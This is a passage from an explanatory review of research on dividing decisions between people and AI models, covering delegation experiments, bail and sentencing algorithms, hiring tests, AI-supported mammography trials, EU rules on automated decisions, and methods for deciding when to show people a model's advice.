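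The concern that people will lose skill through lack of practice is also untested so far. A radiologist who stops reading sharp images may become worse at reading them, but Bondi and colleagues' participants worked for only 20 to 30 minutes and Hemmer and colleagues' for about ten, which is far too short to show whether this happens.

In the invented hospital, the radiologist never sees the sharp images while the model is running, so getting worse at reading them would do no harm until the model broke down. If the radiologist's accuracy on sharp images had fallen from 80% to 70% by then, the radiologist working alone would get 74 of the 100 images right instead of 80.

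Lower accuracy on the deferred images reduces the number of correct images every day, but the effects researchers have measured are smaller than the ten-point drop considered earlier, which lowered the total from 89 to 85. A gain of 3.5 points, like the one from the Serengeti deferral note, would add 1.4 correct images. The untested effects would have to be much larger to cancel the eight-image advantage of dividing the cases.

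### When people decide what to hand over

A person can also divide the cases by choosing which ones to give to the model without seeing its answers. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) points out that this requires people to assess both their own abilities and the AI's.

*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019 working paper, published in a journal in 2022) compared letting people choose which cases to hand to an AI with letting the AI choose. In the first experiment, 449 online workers each classified 100 images of everyday objects and animals, with ten possible answers per image. One group could hand any image to an AI system. These workers knew the AI's overall accuracy and earned five cents for every correct answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's.

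| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People classify every image | 71.7% |
| AI classifies every image | 77.0% |
| People choose which images to give the AI | 74.0% |
| AI chooses which images to give people | 87.0% |
| Right whenever either the person or the AI is right | 89.9% |

People would have gained 18 points if they had handed the AI exactly the images they would have got wrong. They actually gained 2.4 points, which could be due to chance, and did worse than the AI alone. The AI deferred an image to a person whenever its stated chance of being right was below 71.7%, the people's average accuracy. This rule gained 10 of a possible 13 points.

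The people in the AI's group classified all 100 images, and Fügener and colleagues calculated afterwards what would have happened if the AI had deferred some of them. The 87.0% therefore depends on the assumption that people classify deferred images as accurately as they classify the same images when they do all 100. But the AI's choices led by 13 points, so they would still lead if people's accuracy on the deferred images fell by less than that, however many images were deferred.

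When the researchers lowered the images' resolution, the AI's accuracy fell to 54% and people scored 48%. Dividing the images between people and the AI according to the AI's confidence would still have raised accuracy to about 63%.

### Why people hand over the wrong cases

Fügener and colleagues attribute this to people misjudging their own accuracy. To test that explanation, they asked 453 new participants to rate their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group chose freely which images to hand over to the model. The researchers advised a second group to hand over every image they rated below 4. For a third group, the system handed over those images automatically.

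| Group | Images given to the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Advised to hand over uncertain images | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Automatic handover of uncertain images | 33.5% | 77.5% |

The advice more than doubled the number of images people gave to the AI, so most people were willing to use it. Even automatic handover only brought accuracy to about the AI's own level. Participants could judge difficulty only among the easier images. On images that fewer than 70% of people could classify, their average certainty was unrelated to difficulty.

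Participants in the free-choice group were still more accurate when they were more certain. They were right on 43% of the images they kept with the lowest certainty and 87% of those they kept with the highest. Part of the problem was that the AI often failed on the same images as people. The figures from the first experiment imply that the AI was right on only 64% of the images a person would have got wrong, compared with 77% overall, so handing over those images often didn't fix the mistake.

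Reluctance may also matter more than Fügener and colleagues allow. They acknowledge that some participants in the automatic group may have overstated their certainty to keep the AI from taking their images. In a later experiment with 289 people, participants averaged only about 54% accuracy, compared with the AI's 77%, yet half of them handed over no more than one image in 100. Showing people their own answer, the AI's and the correct one after every image did not change how many images they handed over or how accurate they were. Overconfidence could explain this, but so could inattention or a wish to do the work oneself.

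Beliefs about the AI can be wrong as well. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used the same simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The assistant's accuracy differed between tasks, but participants carried their opinion of it from one task to the next. Those who rated its accuracy 10 points higher after one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. As they saw its results, they revised their estimates about half as much as Bayes' rule requires.

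Whether participants relied on the assistant depended mainly on these estimates, and less on their confidence in themselves. Biswas and colleagues use "delegation" to mean accepting the assistant's output, which is closer to taking advice than to handing over a case unseen. But the same errors in people's estimates would affect both choices. Someone impressed by an assistant's grammar may trust it too much with a travel plan, and be too slow to correct that mistake.

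People who are comfortable delegating to AI don't necessarily get better results. In a small study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants' comfort with delegating correlated strongly (0.68) with their confidence in the finished work, but not significantly with its completeness or validity.

### Experts who both delegate and take advice

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor and colleagues observed the same people making both kinds of choice. They organised a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16. Over 24 games, the researchers recorded 387 decisions about whether to let an AI answer without seeing its answer first, and 1,440 about whether to adopt an AI's answer after seeing it.

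The AI teammates gave the unseen answers on "tossup" questions, where a moderator reads clues that get steadily easier and any player can interrupt to answer. A wrong answer can lose the team points and stops it from answering that question again. The AI teammates interrupted on their own and were wrong 29.4% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the human players. A team that distrusted an AI could only mute it for the rest of the game.

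The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active. Teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight, even though they chose the best moment to mute only 9% of the time. They muted too late in 73% of cases, usually after the AI had lost them points. They muted too early in 18% of cases, by almost ten questions out of 20. These figures are partly guesswork, because when an AI interrupts with a wrong answer, nobody can know whether a human teammate would have got the question right.

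On "bonus" questions, the team agreed on an answer, then saw two AIs' answers, confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

| Answer to bonus questions | Right |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two AIs | 77.6% |
| Team or at least one AI | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams' final answers were slightly better than if they had chosen a right answer every time they or the AIs had proposed one, because the teams sometimes found a right answer that nobody had proposed earlier. Over the tournament, teams also learned to choose the right AI more often when the two disagreed, going from 27.1% of cases to 75.0%. They did not learn this from the AIs' stated confidence, since teams were right only 52.3% of the time when they cited confidence scores as the reason for their choice.

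The experts handled both choices well, but the study can't show which one people are better at, because the two kinds of question differed and a muting decision covered many future questions while an adoption decision covered one. The organisers also wrote questions to expose the weaknesses of both people and AIs, so the teams may have had more to gain from combining their answers than they would in ordinary work.

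These results are compatible with Fügener and colleagues'. Their workers had to judge whether they would be right about each image, while the trivia teams had to judge whether an AI was reliable overall and could watch it succeed and fail. A radiologist might likewise be able to say that a model is bad at a certain kind of scan without knowing which of their own readings are wrong. A hospital could use such knowledge to set the rule and let the system divide the individual cases.

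### Models that decide when to involve a person

Language models can now make this decision without a separately trained rule. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, tested four of them in a maze game. The model and a person each controlled a figure, and the team won when either figure reached the target. On each turn, the model could move its own figure, ask the person to move in a particular direction, or let the person choose the direction.

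Three of the models could solve almost every maze alone. When their own route was at least as short as the person's, they nearly always made the first move themselves. When the person's route was shorter, they involved the person on 77.5% to 82.5% of first moves. The fourth model, Command R, solved only 22% of the mazes alone, and whether it involved the person depended little on who was closer. The four human players were all authors of the paper. Distances in a maze are also much easier to compare than two people's chances of reading a scan correctly.

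Whenever one of the models handed over the first move, it also suggested a direction. The person could ignore the suggestion, but the model had already influenced the decision. If a hospital let such a model divide its cases and wanted the radiologist's independent reading, it would have to stop the model from adding its opinion.

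## What happens in courts, hiring and medical screening

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers knew the right answer to every case, and a mistake cost the participant a few cents at most. Judges, employers and doctors make decisions that have larger consequences and are harder to check. Their work also tests the last two assumptions of learning to defer, that the assignment is binding and that a person's involvement matters only for the decision it produces and the fixed cost it adds.

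### Why overrides are hard to judge

A bail judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The court later finds out whether released defendants committed *misconduct*, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new offence, but nobody learns what detained defendants would have done. The decision therefore determines which cases have a known outcome, which researchers call the *selective labels problem*. Employers have the same problem with applicants they reject, and so do hospitals with patients they send home without further tests.

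Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them (15%) commit misconduct. An algorithm would also release 800, including 700 of the people the judge released, 91 of whom commit misconduct. The judge detained the other 100, so their outcomes are unknown. The algorithm's misconduct rate could be anywhere from 11.4% (91 in 800), if none of those 100 would have committed misconduct, to 23.9% (191 in 800), if all of them would have. Because the judge's 15% falls within that range, the records can't show whether the judge or the algorithm chose better.

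Many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so researchers can use one judge's defendants to estimate how the algorithm would have done with another's. Suppose a very lenient colleague receives similar defendants and releases everyone the algorithm would release. If 12.5% of the people the algorithm would release commit misconduct, that is a good estimate of the algorithm's rate, and the first judge's 15% is worse.

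Few judges release everyone, so Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared misconduct rates across judges with different release rates and extended the trend to estimate the rate for a judge who does. Without this step, their data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

### Bail judges who can override an algorithm

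Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They did so in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining.

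A judge might override the algorithm only because they prefer to release more people, which isn't a mistake. To account for this, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

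The researchers also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. This result is much less certain than the 2.4-point gap between the judges and the algorithm, which is almost five times its standard error. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. The estimate for releasing everyone is 14.7%, with a standard error of one point, so the difference could be due to chance.

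The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges were better, although former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among them. Both groups used the facts that went into the algorithm's score in similar ways, and differed mainly in how they used other information.

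The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact is a strong predictor of risk. They gave too little weight to warnings from court staff that did predict misconduct. They also reacted to unrelated events. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate did not change significantly.

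The better judges were also 9 points more likely to require treatment for drug or alcohol problems, while the weaker ones more often demanded money bail. If treatment prevents misconduct, some of the better judges' advantage comes from requiring it and not from predicting behaviour more accurately. Learning to defer does not account for this kind of contribution.

A court could try to let only its better judges override the algorithm. Judges' performance was fairly stable. A judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases did about 0.7 points worse in the second half. But Angelova and colleagues consider the estimates for individual judges too imprecise to show reliably which judges are better.

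The main objection is that judges may have aims other than preventing misconduct. The law in this court allows no other aim at the bail stage, but judges may still have one. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violence, and got similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also compared defendants of similar age, race, education or seriousness of charge, and in each group at least 74% of judges did worse. These checks don't cover a defendant's job or family, which a judge might also consider.

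The judges in this city also had little chance to gather contextual information. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. Judges who question defendants and hear from their lawyers might add more to an algorithm's prediction, or they might only react to more irrelevant details.

### Risk scores in sentencing

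Judges have more than one legitimate aim in sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a risk score that Virginia introduced statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. The state wanted to keep the quarter of these offenders least likely to reoffend out of prison or jail. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, a ticked box on the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment.

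Judges in Virginia must explain in writing any sentence outside the state's guidelines. But the risk score only added a lighter option to the guidelines for low-risk offenders, so a judge could still jail them without giving a reason. Fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative punishment received one. The score still had some influence, since offenders just below the low-risk cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

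To avoid the selective labels problem, Stevenson and Doleac examined the effect of the whole policy instead of judging individual overrides. They compared offenders eligible for the score with those who weren't, before and after its introduction. They counted new felony convictions within three years of sentencing, even for people who spent part of that time in prison. The overall incarceration rate for eligible offenders did not change, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time.

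One reason was that judges were lenient toward young offenders. Young people had high scores because youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations.

| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always complied |
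|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

An analysis that counted only reoffending would treat this leniency as an error. A judge who believes that a 19-year-old deserves a second chance may know the risk and accept it. A rule trained on reoffending would send such cases to the model because the model is better at predicting crime, although crime is only part of what the judge has to consider.

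An override can do harm even when the judge has other aims. In the courts where the score had the most influence, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient toward white defendants than toward Black defendants with the same score.

Weak prediction may also explain why the policy did not reduce crime. Neither Virginia's score nor one that Stevenson and Doleac built explained more than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Judges also shared the decision with prosecutors, who have a large say over the sentence in a guilty plea, and nearly nine in ten convictions came from guilty pleas.

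Stevenson and Doleac expected judges' reluctance to jail young people to affect bail decisions also, which would mean earlier research had exaggerated judges' errors. Later results from Angelova and colleagues suggest that this reluctance isn't the main explanation for the apparent errors in the city they studied, because most judges still did worse than the algorithm when compared only on defendants of similar age.

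### Recommendations and blame

A recommendation can change a decision without changing what the judge believes. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only raise the maximum sentence in the guidelines, but average sentences for sex offenders fell after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from criticism if someone they treated leniently committed another crime. In interviews, many judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

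In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright argues that the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Being observed had the opposite effect on the freelancers, who switched to an AI's answer less often when an evaluator could see it. In both cases, outside attention changed how much people followed the advice without making them better at choosing when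 to follow it.

If a court trained a rule for dividing cases between judges and an algorithm on judges' past decisions, the rule would partly reflect their fear of blame. If the court then made the algorithm's decisions binding, judges would no longer be responsible for those cases, and they might decide their remaining cases differently.

### Managers who hire against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. The firms paid for several weeks of training, yet half of the workers who had left stayed no more than 99 days, so the researchers used length of employment as their main measure of a good hire.

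Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer than those hired before, after adjusting for differences between locations and periods. The researchers also counted *exceptions*, in which a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. Some groups of applicants offer more opportunities for exceptions than others, so the researchers divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible, which gave an average of 22%.

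Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Hires stayed about 6% less time when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, even among managers at the same location who chose from similar applicants. The test lengthened employment by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

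The data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had declined an offer would appear to have made an exception. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely, and got similar results.

They also found a partial way around the selective labels problem. Some applicants whom a manager passed over got a job at the same firm in a later month. Green applicants in this position stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants also stayed 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, but this difference could be due to chance. The comparison may make the test look better than it is, since managers presumably went back to the most promising of the people they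 had passed over.

Managers could also have been looking for qualities other than staying in the job. Hoffman and colleagues examined output per hour for 62,427 people at six of the firms and found no sign that exceptions produced faster workers. Other qualities might still have mattered to the managers, but fewer qualities matter in such simple, solitary work than in most jobs.

These results suggest that many exceptions were mistakes, but they don't show that a firm should ban exceptions. The firms did not assign exception rates to managers at random, and some managers may have had good reasons for the exceptions they made. The recruiters also generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their errors. Hoffman and colleagues expect human judgment to be more valuable for skilled and complex work.

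### Breast screening

Breast-screening programmes use X-rays called mammograms to find cancer in women without symptoms. Many programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and further discussion may settle disagreements. Most mammograms show no cancer and radiologists are in short supply, so the second reading is an obvious candidate for automation.

In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read each mammogram that the model rated as low or intermediate risk, and two read each one it rated as high risk. According to Lund University, the model also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists.

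The trial therefore combined both arrangements. The model's score determined how many radiologists read each image, which is a form of assignment, and on most images the model in effect replaced the second reader. But a radiologist still examined every mammogram and saw the model's marks, and people decided which women to call back, so the diagnosis followed the advice arrangement.

Screening also has a selective labels problem, because women whom radiologists don't call back have no further tests. Researchers deal with this by counting *interval cancers*. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers,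 that screening detected. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

The detection figures come from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The news service HealthDay (2026) and the medical reference service epocrates reported the final results.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
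| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | HealthDay |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | epocrates |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | epocrates |

AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%, close to the 50% reduction from giving every mammogram one reader instead of two. The trial was designed to test whether interval cancers would become much more common with AI support, and they did not. They were 12% less common, but this difference could be due to chance.

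The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because the total number of cancers found also differed between the groups. Adding the first two rows gives about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 6.8 without it, though random assignment should have made the real numbers nearly equal. Some of the extra cancers are probably ones that standard reading would have found in a later round. Others may be *overdiagnosis*, meaning cancers that would never have harmed the woman. According to the position paper, a real benefit is more likely because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, but many harmless cancers would look the same. If the AI mainly found cancers earlier, the women in its group should have fewer cancers in the next round.

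MASAI also can't show which part of the arrangement produced the gain. The marks may have helped radiologists find more cancers while the score only saved time, or radiologists may have looked more closely at images that the model rated as high risk. Separating these effects would require a third group in which the score determined the number of readers but nobody saw the marks.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the results of the German PRAIM study, which covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. The model only advised radiologists, although its labelling of some mammograms as normal can look like assigning those cases to the model. The German programme requires two radiologists to read every image. The model also had a "safety net", which issued an alert when a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but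 the model had classified it as highly suspicious. The radiologist could then reconsider that judgement or dismiss the alert.

With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not call more women back. The safety net resembles the procedure in which people answer before seeing the advice. It issued alerts on 3,959 mammograms. Radiologists dismissed almost three-quarters of them, but the 1,077 they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses, which accounted for many of the extra diagnoses.

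Radiologists in PRAIM chose when to use the AI software rather than being assigned to use it at random, so the women in the two groups may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments did not remove. Detection rose similarly in MASAI, which makes the PRAIM result more credible.

In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. If the AI's score exceeded a set limit, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The table compares these designs with the use of ChestLink worked out in the Danish X-ray study.

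| Design | What the model settles | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Whether one or two radiologists read the image | Every diagnosis, with the model's marks visible |
| PRAIM | Nothing | Every diagnosis, with the model's label or alert visible |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Which additional cases go to group discussion | Every diagnosis, after two readings without the model |
| ChestLink in the Danish study | The final report on high-confidence normal X-rays | Every other X-ray |

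Only ChestLink's rule would let the model decide a case in the way learning to defer assumes, and the Danish researchers calculated its results from past images. The screening studies provide good evidence that a model can allocate radiologists' time, but little evidence about letting it make the diagnosis.

### The proposal to separate the roles

In the 2025 editorial mentioned earlier, Rajpurkar and Topol respond to experiments in which radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing a model's predictions. They describe three ways to separate the roles of radiologists and AI.

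The AI could prepare a case, for instance by collecting the relevant parts of the patient's history, before the radiologist interprets the image. Or the radiologist could interpret the image first, and the AI could then do later tasks, such as drafting the report. The hospital could also divide the cases, giving some to the AI alone, some to the radiologist alone and some to both.

Only dividing the cases counts as assignment in the sense used in learning to defer. The other two divide the tasks within a case. They avoid showing the radiologist a predicted diagnosis, but the model still has influence. If it selects which parts of a patient's history to show, it can change the diagnosis by leaving something out. If it drafts the report, the radiologist who signs it may overlook a mistake in the wording.

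The editorial proposes a framework but does not test it. MASAI is some evidence against strictly separating the roles, because its radiologists saw the model's marks and the programme still found more cancers with far fewer readings. But this doesn't show that mixing the roles was the best choice, since screening with the same risk scores but without the marks might have done better or worse.

### What the law allows

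An organisation might not be allowed to divide cases between people and a model, even if doing so produced better results. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article permits such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

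A decision based on health data also needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A hospital that let a model clear X-rays on its own might have to meet this condition, depending on whether a court considered a "normal" report a decision with significant effects. The effects would clearly be significant for a patient whose cancer the model missed.

A model's output can fall under these rules even when it is called advice. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. Guidelines from European data-protection authorities also require human involvement to be meaningful. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and routinely approving the model's output doesn't count.

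The EU's AI Act classifies many systems used in hiring, courts and medicine as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must be made aware of the danger of relying on it too much. Under an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

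Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't require a person to decide every case. A hospital could let a model clear X-rays while a radiologist monitored its error rate and could reverse its reports or switch it off. But learning to defer assumes that the assignment of cases is strictly binding, and under this arrangement it would not be. For courts, however, the Act's preamble states that final decisions must remain a human activity.

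Stevenson and Doleac note that US courts have placed few restrictions on risk scores in criminal cases. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a private company's score when sentencing, but not to treat it as the deciding factor. Wisconsin judges can therefore use the score as advice, but they can't assign some sentencing decisions to the model.

Liability also gives organisations a reason to keep a person involved. If a radiologist signs a report, an injured patient can claim that the radiologist was negligent. If the model issues the report alone, the claim is more likely to be against the hospital or the manufacturer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes the basis for a claim against the manufacturer clearer by treating software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

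### When someone has to sign

Suppose the invented hospital from earlier gives its 60 sharp X-rays to the model, which reads 57 of them correctly, and the hospital's lawyers then insist that a radiologist sign every report. If the radiologist signs without looking, the results don't change, and the hospital has only the appearance of human oversight. If the radiologist examines each image with the model's answer in view and can change that answer, the hospital is again using the model as an adviser for those 60 images.

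This could improve the results or make them worse. The radiologist alone is right on 80% of the 60 sharp images. If the two make independent errors, only the model is right on 11.4 images and only the radiologist on 2.4. To avoid lowering accuracy, the radiologist would have to be at least 4.75 times as likely to overrule the model when only the radiologist is right as when only the model is right. A radiologist who settled the disagreements at random would get 52.5 of the 60 right instead of 57. The total for all 100 images would fall from 89 to 84.5, losing more than half of the advantage that dividing the images had over using the model alone.

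Signing also takes time. If the time for each reading again counts as 0.05 errors, examining the 60 images counts as three errors, which is as many as the model makes on them. Careful review would therefore leave the hospital no better off even if the radiologist corrected all the model's mistakes and introduced none, and worse off otherwise.

A hospital could keep more of the benefit by having radiologists review a random sample of the model's reports, which would also reveal some of its mistakes. Another option is to review cases at the patient's request, as the GDPR requires for some automated decisions. This works better for a rejected loan applicant, who knows about the rejection, than for a patient whose cancer the model missed. That patient has been told that no cancer was found and has no reason to ask for a review.

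## Methods that predict how a person will respond to advice

If a hospital's lawyers insist on a radiologist's signature, the hospital can't let the model decide any X-ray, but it can still choose for which X-rays the radiologist sees the model's output. To choose well, it has to predict how the output will change the radiologist's answers.

Learning to defer doesn't predict how a person will respond to advice, because it assumes that the model has *no influence* on the person. It also assumes *no spillover* (the answer to one case doesn't depend on what happens with other cases), *stable answers* (past answers predict future ones), *binding assignment*, and *fixed cost* (involving the person matters only through their decision and a set cost). Several newer methods drop some of these assumptions.

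### Two error rates for the same person

Learning to defer needs one error rate for the person on a case that looks like x. If the person may or may not see the model's output, there are two:

r₀(x) = the chance that the person is wrong without the output

r₁(x) = the chance that the person is wrong with the output

The difference between them is the *value of information*:

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

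If this value is 0.15, showing the output prevents 15 errors in every 100 such cases. If it is negative, showing the output causes errors. The curve V from the fact-checking experiment was a version of 1 − r₁ that depended only on the model's probability.

Nobody can observe the same person's decision on the same occasion both with and without the model's advice. A radiologist who has seen the model's output can't read the X-ray again as if they hadn't. Asking for an unassisted answer first doesn't solve this, because committing to an answer changes how people use advice, as it did for the veterinary radiologists.

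*Should I stay or should I show?* treats the choice of whether to show someone the model's output like a drug trial, in which the output is the treatment and the result is whether the person's decision is right. At least two people from the same pool judge each case, one with the output and one without. If the people who see the output are chosen at random, the difference in errors on similar cases estimates the value of showing it. This estimate is an average for the whole pool and may be wrong for a particular person.

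Records of ordinary use can make helpful advice look harmful if people ask for it mainly on hard cases. Suppose a model's advice reduces a radiologist's errors from 10% to 8% on easy X-rays and from 40% to 30% on hard ones, but the radiologist asks for it only on the hard ones. The recorded error rate will be 30% with the advice and 10% without it.

Even a randomised study has to assume no spillover, meaning that what people saw on earlier cases does not affect their answer to the present one. This is doubtful, because Schultze and colleagues found that most of the benefit people got from advice came from learning from it on earlier cases.

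### When to show the model's output

Support can be expensive. It might be a laboratory test, or a prediction that takes time to consider. *Should I stay or should I show?* lets an organisation set a budget B, the largest share of cases on which people may receive support. Its method, *Learning to Selectively Disclose*, aims at the best rule within that budget:

show the output when VoI(x) ≥ max(0, q)

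Here q is the value that a share B of the cases exceed. With a budget B of 30%, the rule picks the 30% of cases with the highest value, then drops any where the output would do harm.

In an invented example, a hospital has three equally common kinds of X-ray.

| Kind of X-ray | Errors without the output | Errors with the output | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred image | 40% | 38% | +2 points |
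| Faint fracture | 25% | 10% | +15 points |
| Old scar | 10% | 16% | −6 points |

The average error rate is 25% if radiologists never see the output and 21.3% if they always do. If the hospital can show the output on only one kind of X-ray, it should choose faint fractures, which lowers the rate to 20%. If it instead chose the kind radiologists most often get wrong, it would pick the blurred images, and the rate would fall only to 24.3%. If it can show the output on two kinds, it should choose faint fractures and blurred images, which lowers the rate to 19.3%. It shouldn't show the output on old scars even if it could, because the output makes those readings worse.

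This rule compares only showing the model's output with hiding it. If the model alone were wrong on just 8% of faint fractures, letting it decide those cases would be better than either. The three-way rule for radiologists included the option of letting the model decide.

Small benefits take many readings to measure. To estimate the two-point benefit on blurred images with a standard error of one point, the hospital would need about 4,750 readings with the output and as many without it. The researchers prove a loose limit on how much harm poor estimates can do. If the estimated values are typically off by 10 points and the rule shows the output on 30% of cases, people's error rate could be up to 5.5 points higher than if they never saw the output.

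The researchers first tested the method on answers that people had given in earlier experiments. When people had to spot fraudulent emails, always showing the model's answer lowered their accuracy from about 79% to 76%. The learned rule reached about 81% when it showed the answer on 30% of emails, but the test set had only about 200 emails, so the two-point gain over never showing the answer is weak evidence. On distorted photographs, always showing a short list of likely answers raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%, and the best rule added only one more point.

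### Advice that people didn't ask for

They then ran two experiments with 545 people, who each judged 20 emails or 20 photographs. Some participants chose when to see the support, up to a limit of 6 or 14 of the 20 cases. For the others, the learned rule determined when it appeared. The table also gives the accuracy the second group would have had if the model's answer had replaced theirs whenever they saw the support.

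| | Person chose when to see support | Rule chose | Rule chose, and the model's answer counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on photographs | 77% | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy on emails | 83% | 82% | 85% |
| Followed the support on photographs | 93% | 91% | – |
| Followed the support on emails | 96% | 85% | – |

The rule did significantly better than people's own choices on photographs. On emails, accuracy did not differ significantly, but people followed the advice much less often when they hadn't asked for it. The researchers suggest that people place more value on things they have chosen themselves.

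A simpler explanation is that people who ask for help are probably unsure of their answer, so they are likely to accept what they are told, while the rule also shows advice to people who have already made up their minds. The researchers compared only emails that the rule would have selected, but two people can differ in how sure they are about the same email. An experiment could separate the explanations by asking everyone whether they want advice and then deciding at random who receives it. The researchers acknowledge that their studies don't establish what caused the difference, or whether it reduced accuracy.

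The last column is in effect an assignment arrangement, because the model decides the cases that the rule selects and the person decides the others. This arrangement was significantly more accurate than advice under the same rule on emails. It was also more accurate on photographs, but the difference narrowly missed significance. Its accuracy was calculated from people's answers, and no group actually worked that way. The experiments also had no group that always saw the support or group that never saw it, so they can't show whether selective advice beats those simpler policies.

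### Learning which support suits which person

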